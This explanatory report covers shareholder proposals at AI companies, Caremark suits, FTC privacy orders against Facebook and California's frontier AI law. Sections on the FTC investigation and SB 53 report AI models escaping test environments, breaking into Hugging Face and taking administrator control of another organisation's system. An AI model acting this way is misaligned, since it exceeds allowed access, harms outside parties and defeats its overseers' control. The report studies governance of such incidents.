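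A company can leave a shareholder proposal off the ballot on any of thirteen grounds. For example, the proposal may deal with ordinary business that managers should handle, or may have won too few votes in earlier years. It may also be improper under the law of the company's home state, which is why most proposals are advisory. Delaware law puts the board in charge of the business, so shareholders generally cannot order directors to stop selling a product, but they can ask for a report on its risks. The board can refuse even if a majority votes for the request. Investors may then vote against the directors at the next election, but a founder with most of the votes can re-elect them.

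Until 2025, a company that wanted to exclude a shareholder proposal usually asked the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator, whether they agreed that it had grounds to do so. The shareholder could respond, and the staff took a side. In November 2025 the staff announced that they would stop judging nearly all of these requests for the 2026 season. According to *The 2026 Proxy Season* (Zepralka, Perry and colleagues, 2026), they cited a shortage of resources after that autumn's government shutdown and the large amount of guidance already available. Companies still had to give notice of an exclusion. If a company stated that it had a reasonable basis for one, the staff would reply that they did not object, without examining the merits. When the paper was written, 158 of 191 notices had received that reply.

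Zepralka and colleagues, who advise companies at the law firm Mayer Brown, found that companies did not use this freedom to exclude materially more shareholder proposals, partly because they feared lawsuits. The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, said that the change "did not create the chaos that many feared" and noted that shareholders had filed only six such suits, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *SEC Chairman Signals Reassessment of Rule 14a-8 Regime*.

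The market-wide average obscures a change at Amazon, the company most inclined to exclude proposals. In 2025 Amazon tried to exclude twelve. The staff agreed on five, the filers withdrew three, and four went to a vote. In 2026 it sought to exclude seven, and none went to a vote, according to *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026) by Glass Lewis, a proxy adviser that recommends to investors how to vote. If the staff had ruled as they did in 2025, about three of the seven would have stayed on the ballot. That is a rough guess from very few cases, and Amazon may have chosen its targets more carefully in 2026.

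In August 2026 the SEC's staff stopped answering exclusion requests of any kind, as Keel, May and colleagues explain in *SEC Completes Its Exit from Rule 14a-8 Review*. In September the SEC (2026) proposed abolishing Rule 14a-8, arguing that it exceeds the agency's legal authority and may have discouraged states from writing their own rules. No state currently requires companies to publish shareholders' proposals, according to the Pulitzer Center's *U.S. Regulator Proposes Another Blow to Corporate Transparency*, so without the rule, companies would largely decide whether to publish them.

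McRitchie (2026), in *Lobby Day*, objects that the SEC put the savings at about $39.6 million a year but gave no dollar value to any benefit of the rule. McRitchie campaigns to keep the rule, but this is a fair complaint about a cost-benefit analysis. The SEC also wants to let management cast other shareholders' votes on a proposal that management has left off the proxy card, unless those shareholders tick a box to prevent it. The comment period ended on 20 November, and a final decision could come before the 2027 meetings.

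### The results in 2026

Glass Lewis calculated that average support for AI proposals at the three companies fell from 21.4% in 2024 to 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026. The highest support in 2026 was 18.4%, for a proposal that Amazon report on how data centres and AI would affect its ability to meet its targets for cutting greenhouse gas emissions. Similar proposals won about 7% at Alphabet and Meta.

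The least successful proposal, which asked Amazon to create an advisory council on AI with a focus on workers, received 0.001% support, according to Glass Lewis. Someone seems to have raised it at the meeting, when nearly everyone had already voted, without getting it into the proxy statement, so the figure is probably poor evidence of what investors think of such a council. The same thing happened at Alphabet in 2023 with a proposal on executives' stock awards, for which *2023 Annual Meeting of Stockholders* (2023) records 8,959 votes in favour and 12.8 billion against. If the SEC abolishes its rule on shareholder proposals, more of them could be raised this way and receive almost no votes.

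The average may have fallen because the three companies faced more AI proposals in 2026 and some of the new ones were unpopular, rather than because investors lost interest in AI. Where shareholders voted on the same question two years running, the results changed little. Support for a proposal on the risks of using other people's data to train AI went from 12.4% to 12.3% at Alphabet and from 9.9% to 10.2% at Meta, while support for the one on Amazon's emissions fell from 20.1% to 18.4%. The fall from 2024 is much larger and harder to explain. Support for environmental and social proposals has dropped across the market, and the federal government has pressured proxy advisers and large fund managers.

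Investors also seem to dislike proposals to redesign a board. At Alphabet, a proposal to make the audit committee formally responsible for overseeing AI won only 3.7% of the vote. Alphabet replied that the whole board was responsible for AI risks and had "unparalleled technical and scientific depth". Glass Lewis thinks investors were reluctant to overrule directors unless the filer had identified a clear problem and a sensible remedy. It adds that they may also have worried about overloading the audit committee. That is plausible, but the proposal closest to accountability, which would have named the people answerable for AI, won less support than requests for another report.

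### How Alphabet's other shareholders voted

The most popular shareholder proposal at Alphabet in 2026 asked the company to give every share one vote. It failed with 31.2% of the vote. The founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold most of the Class B shares, which carry ten votes each. Class A shares carry one vote and Class C shares none. Alphabet pays its staff in Class C shares, so it can issue as many as it likes without weakening the founders' control. Supporters of equal voting say in PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)* that the company was able to create the non-voting class mainly because of the insiders' ten-vote shares.

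Alphabet does not publish results by share class, but the published totals suggest that about 74% of the votes from shareholders other than the founders were in favour, assuming the founders voted against. The founders had 52.9% of the 14.18 billion possible votes, or about 7.5 billion. Shareholders with 12.95 billion votes took part, which leaves 5.45 billion for everyone except the founders. If 31.2% of the 12.95 billion votes were in favour, that is 4.04 billion, or about 74% of 5.45 billion.

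The true figure is probably a little higher. The 12.95 billion includes about 0.58 billion votes that counted towards attendance but not on this question, because their owners had not told their brokers how to vote. Excluding those leaves 12.37 billion votes, of which 3.85 billion were in favour, and raises support outside the founders to about 79%.

*Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis by the data company behind sec-api.io, gets 96% by excluding all Class B shares rather than only the founders' holdings.

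| Whose votes count | Votes cast (billions) | In favour (billions) | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's | 12.37 | 3.85 | 31% |
| Everyone's except the founders' | 4.87 | 3.85 | 79% |
| Class A shares only | 4.01 | 3.85 | 96% |

The estimate in the last row assumes that every Class B share voted against the proposal, so it subtracts all Class B votes from the votes against. About 0.86 billion Class B votes belong to people other than Page and Brin, and nobody outside the company knows how those people voted. If they had all supported equal voting, Class A support would have been about 75%. The estimate of 96% is therefore the top of a range, though even the bottom is a large majority.

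Meta's shareholders voted on the same question, and 26.5% of the votes cast were in favour. If Mark Zuckerberg, who had 60.8% of the votes, opposed the change, at least two-thirds of the other votes cast must have supported it. At Alphabet, support has hardly changed since 2023, when it was also about 31%. Alphabet (2026) told shareholders that its share structure had brought stability and the "strategic flexibility necessary to lead" in a competitive industry. It also counts a signed proxy that leaves the question blank as a vote against.

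Unequal voting does not explain why the AI proposals failed, however. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* estimates the votes on them without Class B shares, again on the assumption most favourable to the filers. Support rises to 38% for the proposal on training data, 29% for the one requesting a report on AI-generated misinformation and 12% for the audit committee proposal, so none would have passed. Amazon's shares carry equal votes, and its shareholders also rejected every AI proposal.

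The founders' votes can still keep a proposal from coming back. Under the SEC's rule, a company may exclude a proposal that shareholders have voted on once in the past five years if it won less than 5% in the latest vote. The threshold rises to 15% after two votes and 25% after three. The proposal on training data has now failed twice at Alphabet with about 12%, so the company could apparently exclude it from a third vote, even if more than a third of Class A votes were in favour. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* predicts that the proposal will return in 2027, but it seems to apply the 15% threshold a year too late.

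### Whether the votes changed what companies did

A shareholder proposal that fails can still influence a company, since few chief executives want a third of their investors to side with a critic. That influence is difficult to prove because companies seldom admit to giving way, and journalists, employees and politicians are usually interested in the same subjects.

In May 2019, Amazon shareholders voted on two proposals about Rekognition, the company's face recognition software. One asked Amazon to stop selling it to governments unless the board found that it did not contribute to rights violations, and won about 2% of the vote. The other asked for an independent study of the risks and won about 27%. Shareholders voted on the subject again on 27 May 2020, and two weeks later Amazon suspended police use of Rekognition for a year. It later extended the ban indefinitely.

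Protests against the police explain Amazon's decision better than the shareholder vote shortly before it. George Floyd had died under a Minneapolis police officer's knee two days before the 2020 meeting, and protests spread across the country. IBM gave up general-purpose face recognition two days before Amazon acted, and Microsoft announced limits on police sales the day after. Amazon had also continued sales after an earlier shareholder vote. Still, two years of questions from investors may have made the product easier to give up.

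Apple's case is similar. In February 2024 about 37% of votes backed a proposal from the AFL-CIO, a federation of American trade unions, for a report on Apple's use of AI and any ethical guidelines it had adopted. Apple opposed the proposal, but that June it published a short set of principles for responsible AI. It would probably have done so without the vote, since the principles accompanied its first big package of generative AI features and most large technology companies had already issued similar ones.

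The evidence is stronger when a filer withdraws a proposal in return for a promise, because the exchange is explicit. In September 2026 Microsoft agreed to preserve shareholders' right to make proposals through 2027, whatever the SEC decides (Holloway, 2026, *Microsoft to preserve shareholder proposal rights through 2027*). The blogger Mr. CorpGov (2026), in *Shareholder Proposals Concerning... Shareholder Proposals*, describes this as a settlement with the National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative group that also filed the proposals on training data. The concession was small, but it does limit what Microsoft can do if the federal rule disappears.

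Microsoft had made a more substantial deal in 2021, when it agreed to commission an outside review of the human rights effects of its work for police and immigration agencies. In return, a group of investors, many of them religious orders, dropped their proposal. A review does not by itself change a company's sales, however, and some of the same investors are now asking whether Microsoft's checks on its customers work at all. Their proposal, which concerns the misuse of its AI and cloud services, including by armed forces, won over 26% of the vote in 2025 and returns to the ballot on 8 December 2026, according to Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026).

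In September 2025, between the filing of that proposal and the first vote on it, Microsoft cut off some services to an Israeli military unit. The Guardian had reported in August that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers, and employees had been protesting for months. The investors had raised the relevant issue in their proposal, but Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, credited The Guardian's reporting.

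Investors have most power when they replace directors. In 2021 Engine No. 1, a small hedge fund with about 0.02% of ExxonMobil's shares, won three of the oil company's twelve board seats by running its own candidates and persuading the largest fund managers to support them. It argued mainly that Exxon had invested badly and had no credible plan for a world that used less oil, so investors could support the campaign for financial as well as climate reasons. The campaign changed the board, but its effect on the business is much less clear. Exxon then set itself a goal of net-zero emissions from its own operations by 2050, but it also later bought Pioneer, a large shale oil producer, for about $60 billion.

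Nobody could repeat this at Alphabet or Meta while the founders oppose it. A similar campaign could succeed at Amazon or Microsoft, but its organizers would have to persuade shareholders that careless AI development was losing them money, which is hard while profits are growing quickly.

### Suing directors for failed oversight

A shareholder with very few votes can still take a controlling founder to court. Directors of Delaware companies must make a good-faith effort to see that their company obeys the law. Lawyers call this the Caremark duty, after a 1996 case. Shareholders must prove that the directors either made no real attempt to set up a system for learning about problems, or had one and knowingly ignored its warnings. Carelessness is not enough, because the directors must have acted in bad faith. The shareholders sue on behalf of the company, so any damages go to the company.

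Courts used to throw out nearly all of these suits before trial. In 2019 Delaware's supreme court allowed one to proceed against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. The board had no committee or regular procedure for food safety, although this was the most important issue for an ice cream company. Two years later Boeing's directors reached a $237.5 million settlement in a suit over their supervision of aircraft safety, which followed two crashes of the 737 MAX.

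The Caremark case against Facebook's leaders was about privacy. Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on up to 87 million users, most of whom had never agreed to it. Shareholders accused Zuckerberg, his deputy Sheryl Sandberg and several directors of knowingly letting the company break a privacy order from the Federal Trade Commission. The defendants, who included Reed Hastings, now on Anthropic's board, denied wrongdoing. The shareholders wanted them to repay more than $8 billion, including a $5 billion penalty Facebook had paid the commission.

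The plaintiffs first used a Delaware law that lets shareholders inspect a company's records if they can show a credible basis for suspecting misconduct. The directors' internal papers helped the case survive a motion to dismiss in 2023. The trial opened in July 2025, seven years after the first complaint. The defendants settled on the second day, before Zuckerberg or Sandberg had testified. The settlement amount, made public that November, was $190 million, about 2% of what the plaintiffs had sought.

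The suit did several things to check Zuckerberg that no vote at Meta could do. It named individuals as defendants and forced the company to hand over documents, and his 60% of the votes gave him no protection. But directors' insurance commonly covers such settlements, so the defendants may have paid little or nothing. The settlement also spared them from answering questions in public, and the court never ruled on whether they had done wrong. The case took seven years, which is far too slow to stop the release of a dangerous product.

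Another suit seems to have changed how Alphabet's board works. In 2025, to settle claims that its leaders had exposed it to antitrust penalties, Alphabet agreed to set up a board committee for risk and compliance and to spend $500 million over ten years on compliance. It created the committee that October and later cited it as a reason to reject the proposal on the audit committee. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* credits that proposal with prompting the change, but the lawsuit is the likelier cause. The committee met only once in 2025, so it is too early to say how much difference it makes.

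Caremark suits are most likely to succeed when a company has broken the law. Delaware's courts have been reluctant to hold directors liable for misjudging a business risk, and in 2009 they dismissed most of a suit over Citigroup's losses on subprime mortgages. But if the law requires safety tests or incident reports, and directors know the company is skipping them, shareholders have a much stronger case than they would over a risky but lawful release. New AI safety laws could therefore make directors personally liable even where the company's fines are small.

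### Whether investors want what the public wants

In a 2025 Gallup poll, 80% of American adults said the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development. Shareholder support for AI proposals at the three companies was about a tenth as high. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the poll asked about rules for everyone and the proposals mostly asked a single company for a report. But other results also suggest that investors care more about their own rights than about a company's effects on outsiders. At technology companies in 2026, proposals on corporate governance averaged 37% support, while environmental and social ones averaged 13%, according to Cooley's *2026 Proxy Season Highlights* (2026).

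Large investors should arguably care about outsiders for financial reasons. A pension fund typically owns shares across the whole market. If an AI model helped criminals shut down hospitals and banks, the fund would lose money on its other holdings even if the developer did well. Trillium, an investment firm that files many social and environmental proposals, makes a similar argument about the climate in its 2026 proposal at Alphabet, warning that warming could depress returns for "long-term diversified investors". But a pension fund with such broad holdings also owns a great deal of Alphabet, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft, and profits if they grow quickly. Some harms, especially those to people who own nothing, also never affect share prices.

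Fund managers cast most of the votes on behalf of the savers whose money is at stake. They vote on thousands of questions each spring and gain little from studying any one of them, so many consult proxy advisers. Cooley found that social proposals averaged 34% support when ISS, the largest adviser, recommended them and 10% when it did not. Investors may agree with ISS's reasoning, so the gap does not show how much ISS influences them. Either way, a 10% vote is weak evidence of what savers want.

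At Palantir, which sells data analysis software to armed forces and immigration authorities, 56% of votes from outside the company's leadership supported an assessment of its effects on human rights, according to Investor Advocates for Social Justice, which campaigns for such proposals. The result suggests that outside shareholders will back one when the possible harm is plain and closely tied to the company's main business.

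Low support can also reflect competition between developers. If Alphabet alone delayed its models for more testing, its shareholders would bear the cost while Meta or OpenAI took its customers. A law that delayed every developer would avoid that disadvantage. Someone can therefore tell Gallup that the government should slow AI down and, as an investor, vote against slowing it down at one company, without contradicting themselves.

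## The US Federal Trade Commission's orders against Facebook

The shareholders who sued Mark Zuckerberg over privacy accused him of letting Facebook break a 2012 order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law. The FTC has supervised Facebook, now Meta, since that order and fined it $5 billion in 2019. In 2026 the FTC began to investigate OpenAI and Anthropic under the same law.

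### What Facebook agreed to in 2012

The FTC accused Facebook of telling users they could keep information private and then repeatedly making it public. In December 2009, for example, the company changed its settings so that anyone could see details some users had restricted. Facebook settled without admitting wrongdoing and accepted a consent order, which binds a company's future conduct and carries penalties for a breach.

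The order imposed five duties on Facebook, according to the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth. Facebook could not misrepresent the privacy of users' information, and it needed users' express consent before sharing information more widely than their settings allowed. It had to cut off outsiders' access to deleted information within 30 days of its deletion and run a comprehensive privacy programme. It also had to get an outside assessment of its privacy practices every two years for 20 years.

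Facebook paid nothing in 2012. As Law Journal Newsletters (2011) explained, the FTC could not fine a company for a first violation of the general law on deceptive practices, but it could seek $16,000 per violation per day if Facebook broke the order. One commissioner, Thomas Rosch, voted against the settlement, partly because he worried that it might not clearly cover deceptive sharing of information by other companies' apps on Facebook. Such apps were the source of the later problems.

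### How the assessors passed Facebook's privacy programme

Facebook chose and paid its own assessor, the accounting firm PwC, subject to the FTC's approval. In 2017 PwC reported that Facebook's privacy controls had worked with "sufficient effectiveness" over the previous two years. Facebook had known since late 2015 that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained its users' data. Most of the data had left Facebook in 2014, during an earlier period that PwC had also cleared.

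PwC could reach this conclusion without writing anything false because Facebook's managers described their controls and PwC judged whether those controls were working. Wccftech's *FTC and PwC's 2017 Privacy Audit of Facebook* quotes PwC's opinion as being "based upon the Facebook Privacy Program set forth in Management's Assertion".

Suppose the managers write that they protect users from careless app developers by making every developer accept rules against selling data. The assessor confirms that the rules exist and that each developer in a sample accepted them, and finds no fault. One of the developers is Aleksandr Kogan, a researcher who actually did accept Facebook's rules. About 270,000 people installed his personality quiz, which also collected data about their friends, and he passed the data to Cambridge Analytica. The assessor has tested the control, but nobody has asked whether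 accepting the rules stops a developer from breaking them.

This is gaming through a friendly audit, although there is no proof that Facebook planned it. MIT Technology Review noted in 2018 that outsiders did not know whether Facebook had told PwC about Cambridge Analytica. The FTC had approved the arrangement, and the order did not require Facebook to report such incidents. A routine assessment might also miss one dishonest developer among many thousands. But Facebook's managers knew about this one for more than a year of the period that PwC reviewed in 2017, so a direct question about known misuse of data should have revealed it.

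PwC noticed a related problem in its first assessment, in 2013. The New York Times reported in 2018 that the firm had found only "limited evidence" that Facebook checked whether Microsoft and the maker of BlackBerry phones followed its data rules. The FTC removed that finding from the public version. EPIC, a privacy group, obtained the 2017 report through a freedom of information request after the scandal broke, and that text was also redacted (EPIC, 2018). Outsiders who might have questioned the assessments therefore saw them late and with parts missing.

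William Kovacic, a former Republican commissioner, told the Daily Herald that the country had been trying to supervise privacy "on the cheap". In 2019 the FTC had only about 40 full-time staff working on privacy and data security for the whole economy. Having companies pay their own assessors saved the FTC money, but an assessor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient.

### The $5 billion settlement

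The FTC opened an investigation after the scandal and settled with Facebook in July 2019. It alleged that Facebook had broken the 2012 order by misleading users about how much of their data their friends' apps could collect. It also alleged that Facebook had not screened developers before giving them access, and had often based its punishment of those who broke its rules on how much money they brought in. The FTC further alleged that Facebook had used phone numbers that people provided for account security to target advertisements.

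The penalty was by far the largest that any authority had imposed for a privacy violation. It equalled about 9% of Facebook's 2018 revenue of $55.8 billion and 23% of its profit. When news of the amount leaked on 12 July, Facebook's shares rose by nearly 2%, adding about $10 billion to its market value. Investors had expected a large fine since April, when the company set aside $3 billion, so they were probably relieved that the settlement would leave its advertising business intact.

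The new order fixed several faults in the old one, and it runs for another 20 years.

| | 2012 order | 2019 order |
|---|---|---|
| Who picks the assessor? | Facebook, with the FTC's approval | Facebook, with the FTC's approval; the FTC can also remove the assessor |
| Who pays? | Facebook | Facebook |
| What does the assessor rely on? | Largely management's description of the programme | Mainly its own fact-gathering, sampling and testing |
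| Must Facebook report incidents? | No | Yes, within 30 days if they affect 500 or more users |
| Who is responsible inside the company? | Employees whom Facebook designates | Compliance officers, a board privacy committee and Zuckerberg |

According to the FTC (2019), only the new board committee can remove the compliance officers. Zuckerberg and the officers must each certify every quarter that the company is following its privacy programme, and a false certificate exposes them to personal civil and criminal penalties. The person who makes the decisions therefore bears some of the consequences of defiance. However, the committee's independence is limited, because its members are directors and Zuckerberg has enough votes to replace Meta's directors at an annual election.

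The commission approved the settlement by three votes to two. Rohit Chopra, who dissented, argued that the fine might be smaller than Facebook's gains from its violations, and that the order let the company keep deciding for itself how much data to collect. Rebecca Slaughter, who also dissented, would have taken Facebook and Zuckerberg to court. Both dissenters objected that the settlement released the company's executives from liability for past breaches of the 2012 order, although the FTC had not questioned Zuckerberg under oath.

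The majority replied that a lawsuit would have taken years and would probably have won less. They argued that even if the FTC had won, it could not have expected a judge to redesign Facebook's board, and that the agency had to work with the powers Congress had given it. The shareholders' later lawsuit supports their argument, since it was slow and recovered far less. But an FTC lawsuit might have revealed to the public far more of what Facebook's leaders knew.

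Later events support Chopra's point about data collection. In 2021 Apple began to require apps to ask iPhone users for permission before tracking them across other companies' apps and websites. Meta estimated that this limit on data collection would cost it about $10 billion in revenue in 2022 alone, twice the FTC's record fine.

### Whether Facebook changed

Meta says it spent more than $8 billion on its privacy programme between 2019 and early 2025. The order requires it to review the privacy risks of new products before launch. NPR reported in 2025, citing internal documents, that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments, including those for privacy. Automation might catch routine problems faster, but a review that a product team can pass by filling in a questionnaire would be easy to game.

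The evidence on what happens to users' data is less encouraging. In a 2021 document that Vice later published, Facebook's own privacy engineers wrote that they lacked adequate control over how its systems used data, and so could not confidently promise, for example, that a given kind of data would not be used for a given purpose. In 2024 Consumer Reports studied data from 709 Facebook users and found that an average of 2,230 companies had sent Facebook information about each of them. The participants were volunteers and may not be typical, and there is no comparable figure from before 2019. Still, the result is consistent with the order, which made Facebook document and review its data collection but did not require it to collect less.

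The new assessor was harder to satisfy than PwC. In May 2023 the FTC said that the assessor had found serious gaps in Meta's privacy programme, and it accused Meta of breaking the order and misleading parents about a messaging app for children. It proposed to ban Meta from profiting from data on users under 18. The proposal would also have given the outside assessor something close to a veto over releases, because Meta could not have launched a new product until the assessor confirmed in writing that its privacy programme fully complied.

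Meta called the proposal a political stunt and argued that the FTC could not rewrite a settlement on its own. In November 2023 a federal judge declined to stop the agency, and Meta then filed a second lawsuit challenging the constitutionality of the agency's procedures. The better audit had found problems, but the FTC does not appear to have turned the findings into tighter rules by December 2026, more than three years after it proposed the changes.

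### The investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic

The FTC opened its investigation of AI developers in the summer of 2026, before OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. An agency spokesperson confirmed the investigation on 30 September, a day after leading AI companies signed a pledge at the White House to police themselves (Walker, 2026, *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*).

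On 14 October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, which are compulsory requests for evidence similar to subpoenas. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports that each demand ran to more than 50 pages and covered documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. On 26 October the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. It said that people at other AI companies had also received such demands, but did not name them.

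Anthropic has had serious incidents of its own. It disclosed in its prospectus that four models had escaped their test environments and reached real computer systems, in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours. Almazora (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands* that an error in a cybersecurity test with an outside partner had left the models connected to the internet. One model took administrator control of another organisation's system and viewed someone's personal data. Anthropic said it had notified everyone affected and suspended some of its tests.

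The FTC can act against deceptive or unfair practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to them. The request for marketing materials fits this definition, because investigators can compare what a company told customers about its safeguards with what it did. If a developer's safety framework promises a test that the developer skips, the FTC could treat the broken promise as deception. This would make voluntary frameworks more binding, but it would also give companies another reason to weaken their commitments, for example by writing "may consider" instead of "will".

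Unfairness is harder to prove. The FTC must show that a practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, that they cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh it. The Hugging Face attack harmed another company during a test of an unreleased model, unlike the ordinary case, in which a customer loses money. A risk of future catastrophe would be even harder to fit into this legal standard.

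The FTC has one severe remedy, which is to make a company delete its algorithms. In 2021 it ordered Everalbum, a photo app company, to delete face recognition algorithms that it had built from users' pictures without proper consent. An order to delete a frontier model would cost a developer far more than most fines. But the FTC does not license models or approve them before release, and it still generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive or unfair act. The most likely outcome of a strong case is therefore another consent order. Nearly eight years passed between Facebook's first settlement and its fine, and an AI developer could train several generations of models in that time.

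*FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reports that the investigation also covers METR, which evaluates AI models. After its experience with PwC, the FTC has good reason to ask how independent outside evaluators are and what the companies let them see. However, METR is small, and a long investigation could discourage others from doing similar work.

### A commission under the president's control

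Congress designed the FTC to be partly independent of the White House. One party can hold no more than three of its five seats, and by law the president could dismiss a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed Slaughter and the only other Democratic commissioner. According to NOTUS's *Supreme Court Expands Trump's Power Over Independent Agencies*, he told them by letter that their service was "inconsistent with my administration's priorities". Slaughter sued, but on 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled by six votes to three that the limits on dismissal were unconstitutional (Congressional Research Service, *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*, 2026).

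Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the FTC exercises executive power and "must therefore be controlled by the Chief Executive". The democratic argument for presidential control is that voters can punish a president for a bad decision but cannot vote out a commissioner. The FTC also did not supervise Facebook vigilantly between 2012 and 2018, even though it was independent.

For AI developers, the change makes the agency more formidable and less predictable. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also co-chairs the Super Intelligence Force, the president's AI task force, so a company that resists the FTC also resists the White House. But the president can now end an investigation of a company he favours or press one against a critic. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*, quotes Anthropic's warning to investors that its views on safety could bring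 "disproportionate regulatory action". Anthropic has an obvious interest in making an inquiry into its own failures look political. Even so, Ferguson has accused AI firms of frightening Americans to win regulation that protects the firms from smaller competitors, and Anthropic is the only company the FTC has named as a target of its demands for testimony.

A friendlier commission can also release a company from an order. In December 2025 the FTC set aside a 2024 consent order against Rytr, which sells an AI writing tool, citing the president's policy of removing burdens on AI. An order written to last 20 years may therefore end early if the government changes, which gives a company that dislikes its terms a reason to wait or lobby.

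The loss of minority commissioners also makes a weak settlement harder to spot. Chopra and Slaughter had seen the evidence against Facebook, and in their dissents they told the public what the agency had given up in exchange for $5 billion. If the FTC settles with OpenAI or Anthropic while only the president's party sits on the commission, there may be nobody to tell the public what the agency could have demanded.

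## California's frontier AI law and its lawsuit against OpenAI

California has a law specifically for AI developers, while the FTC has to apply a general consumer protection law to them. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026 and requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Developers can now be fined for breaking promises that used to be voluntary, but each company still decides what to promise. California relied on older, more general laws when it sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the break-in at Hugging Face.

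### From SB 1047 to SB 53

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, first proposed a much stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train. Developers would have needed safeguards before training began, including a way to shut the model down completely, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties. Outside auditors would have checked their compliance. If a model did serious harm, the fine could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing that trained it, or 30% for a repeat offence.

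Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it, as Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reported. OpenAI, the start-up incubator Y Combinator and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz had registered lobbyists working on it, according to West Hawaii Today's *Gavin Newsom vetoes California's contentious AI safety bill* (2024). Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, warned that engineers and entrepreneurs would leave the state. Several Democratic members of Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, also objected, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The San Francisco Public Press counted 165 companies and organisations that registered opposition.

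Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that it singled out models by size and cost, so it would burden harmless uses of large models and miss dangerous small ones. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not "wait for a major catastrophe to occur", and asked a group of experts for advice. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of the group's three leaders, was a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust for part of 2026. In June 2025 the group recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies disclose more and outsiders check the disclosures.

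Wiener based SB 53 on that advice, but the legislature removed much of the verification in the last weeks before the vote.

| | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53, summer 2025 draft | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could a company release a model that posed an unreasonable risk? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Did it need independent audits? | Yes | Yes, from 2030 | No |
| Which whistleblowers did it protect? | Employees, contractors, advisers and board members | Employees, contractors, board members and officers | Employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents |
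| What was the largest fine? | 10% of the model's computing cost, or 30% for a repeat offence | $10 million | $1 million per violation |

It is hard to tell who asked for which cut. Wiener's spokesman told the San Francisco Public Press that the changes came from discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups and academics. Anthropic gave technical assistance, and Wiener held talks with TechNet, a trade group for large technology companies. When the reporters asked who had proposed individual edits, his staff said they were "unable to answer these questions". Even after the cuts, trade groups whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta opposed the bill, according to Gizmodo's *California Lawmakers Once Again Challenge Newsom's Tech Ties With AI Bill*.

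Anthropic was the only large developer to support SB 53 publicly. In a letter reproduced in the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), it argued that without the law, competition could push companies to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes. It also wrote that the bill would formalise what it and many competitors already did. That makes its support less impressive, since the law would require little change from Anthropic and would keep its rivals from doing less.

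According to the same document, TechNet, the state Chamber of Commerce and another trade group objected that a company could be fined $1 million for a paperwork error and might not know all the facts about an incident within 15 days. The final law largely addresses both objections, because fines depend on the severity of the violation and companies can amend their reports. The groups had a stronger objection to basing the strictest duties on a developer's revenue, because a small company could also build a dangerous model. They cited the Chinese developer DeepSeek as a small firm with an influential model.

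### What SB 53 requires

Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a large developer's framework must describe how the company handles catastrophic risks. These are risks that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of damage. The framework must cover the company's danger thresholds, its safeguards, its use of outside evaluators and the risks from models it uses only internally. The law does not set the thresholds or a minimum standard for the safeguards.

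The company must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and justify the change. When it releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments under the framework and their results. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, although the law excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. It can redact trade secrets and security details. SB 1047 would have let the attorney general read the unredacted documents, but SB 53 does not give the state that power.

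Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert the authorities if someone is in imminent danger. The reports are confidential. From January 2027 the office must publish an annual summary that does not name the companies.

The whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. A later San Francisco Public Press article compared this with aviation and railway rules, which protect any employee or contractor who reports a hazard. The article overstates the difference by listing SB 53 as offering no protection before harm occurs, since employees on a safety team can warn of a possible catastrophe in advance. But an OpenAI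 engineer on another team who noticed in May 2026 that test agents were reaching the internet might have had no protection under SB 53, even though a warning could have prevented the attack on Hugging Face.

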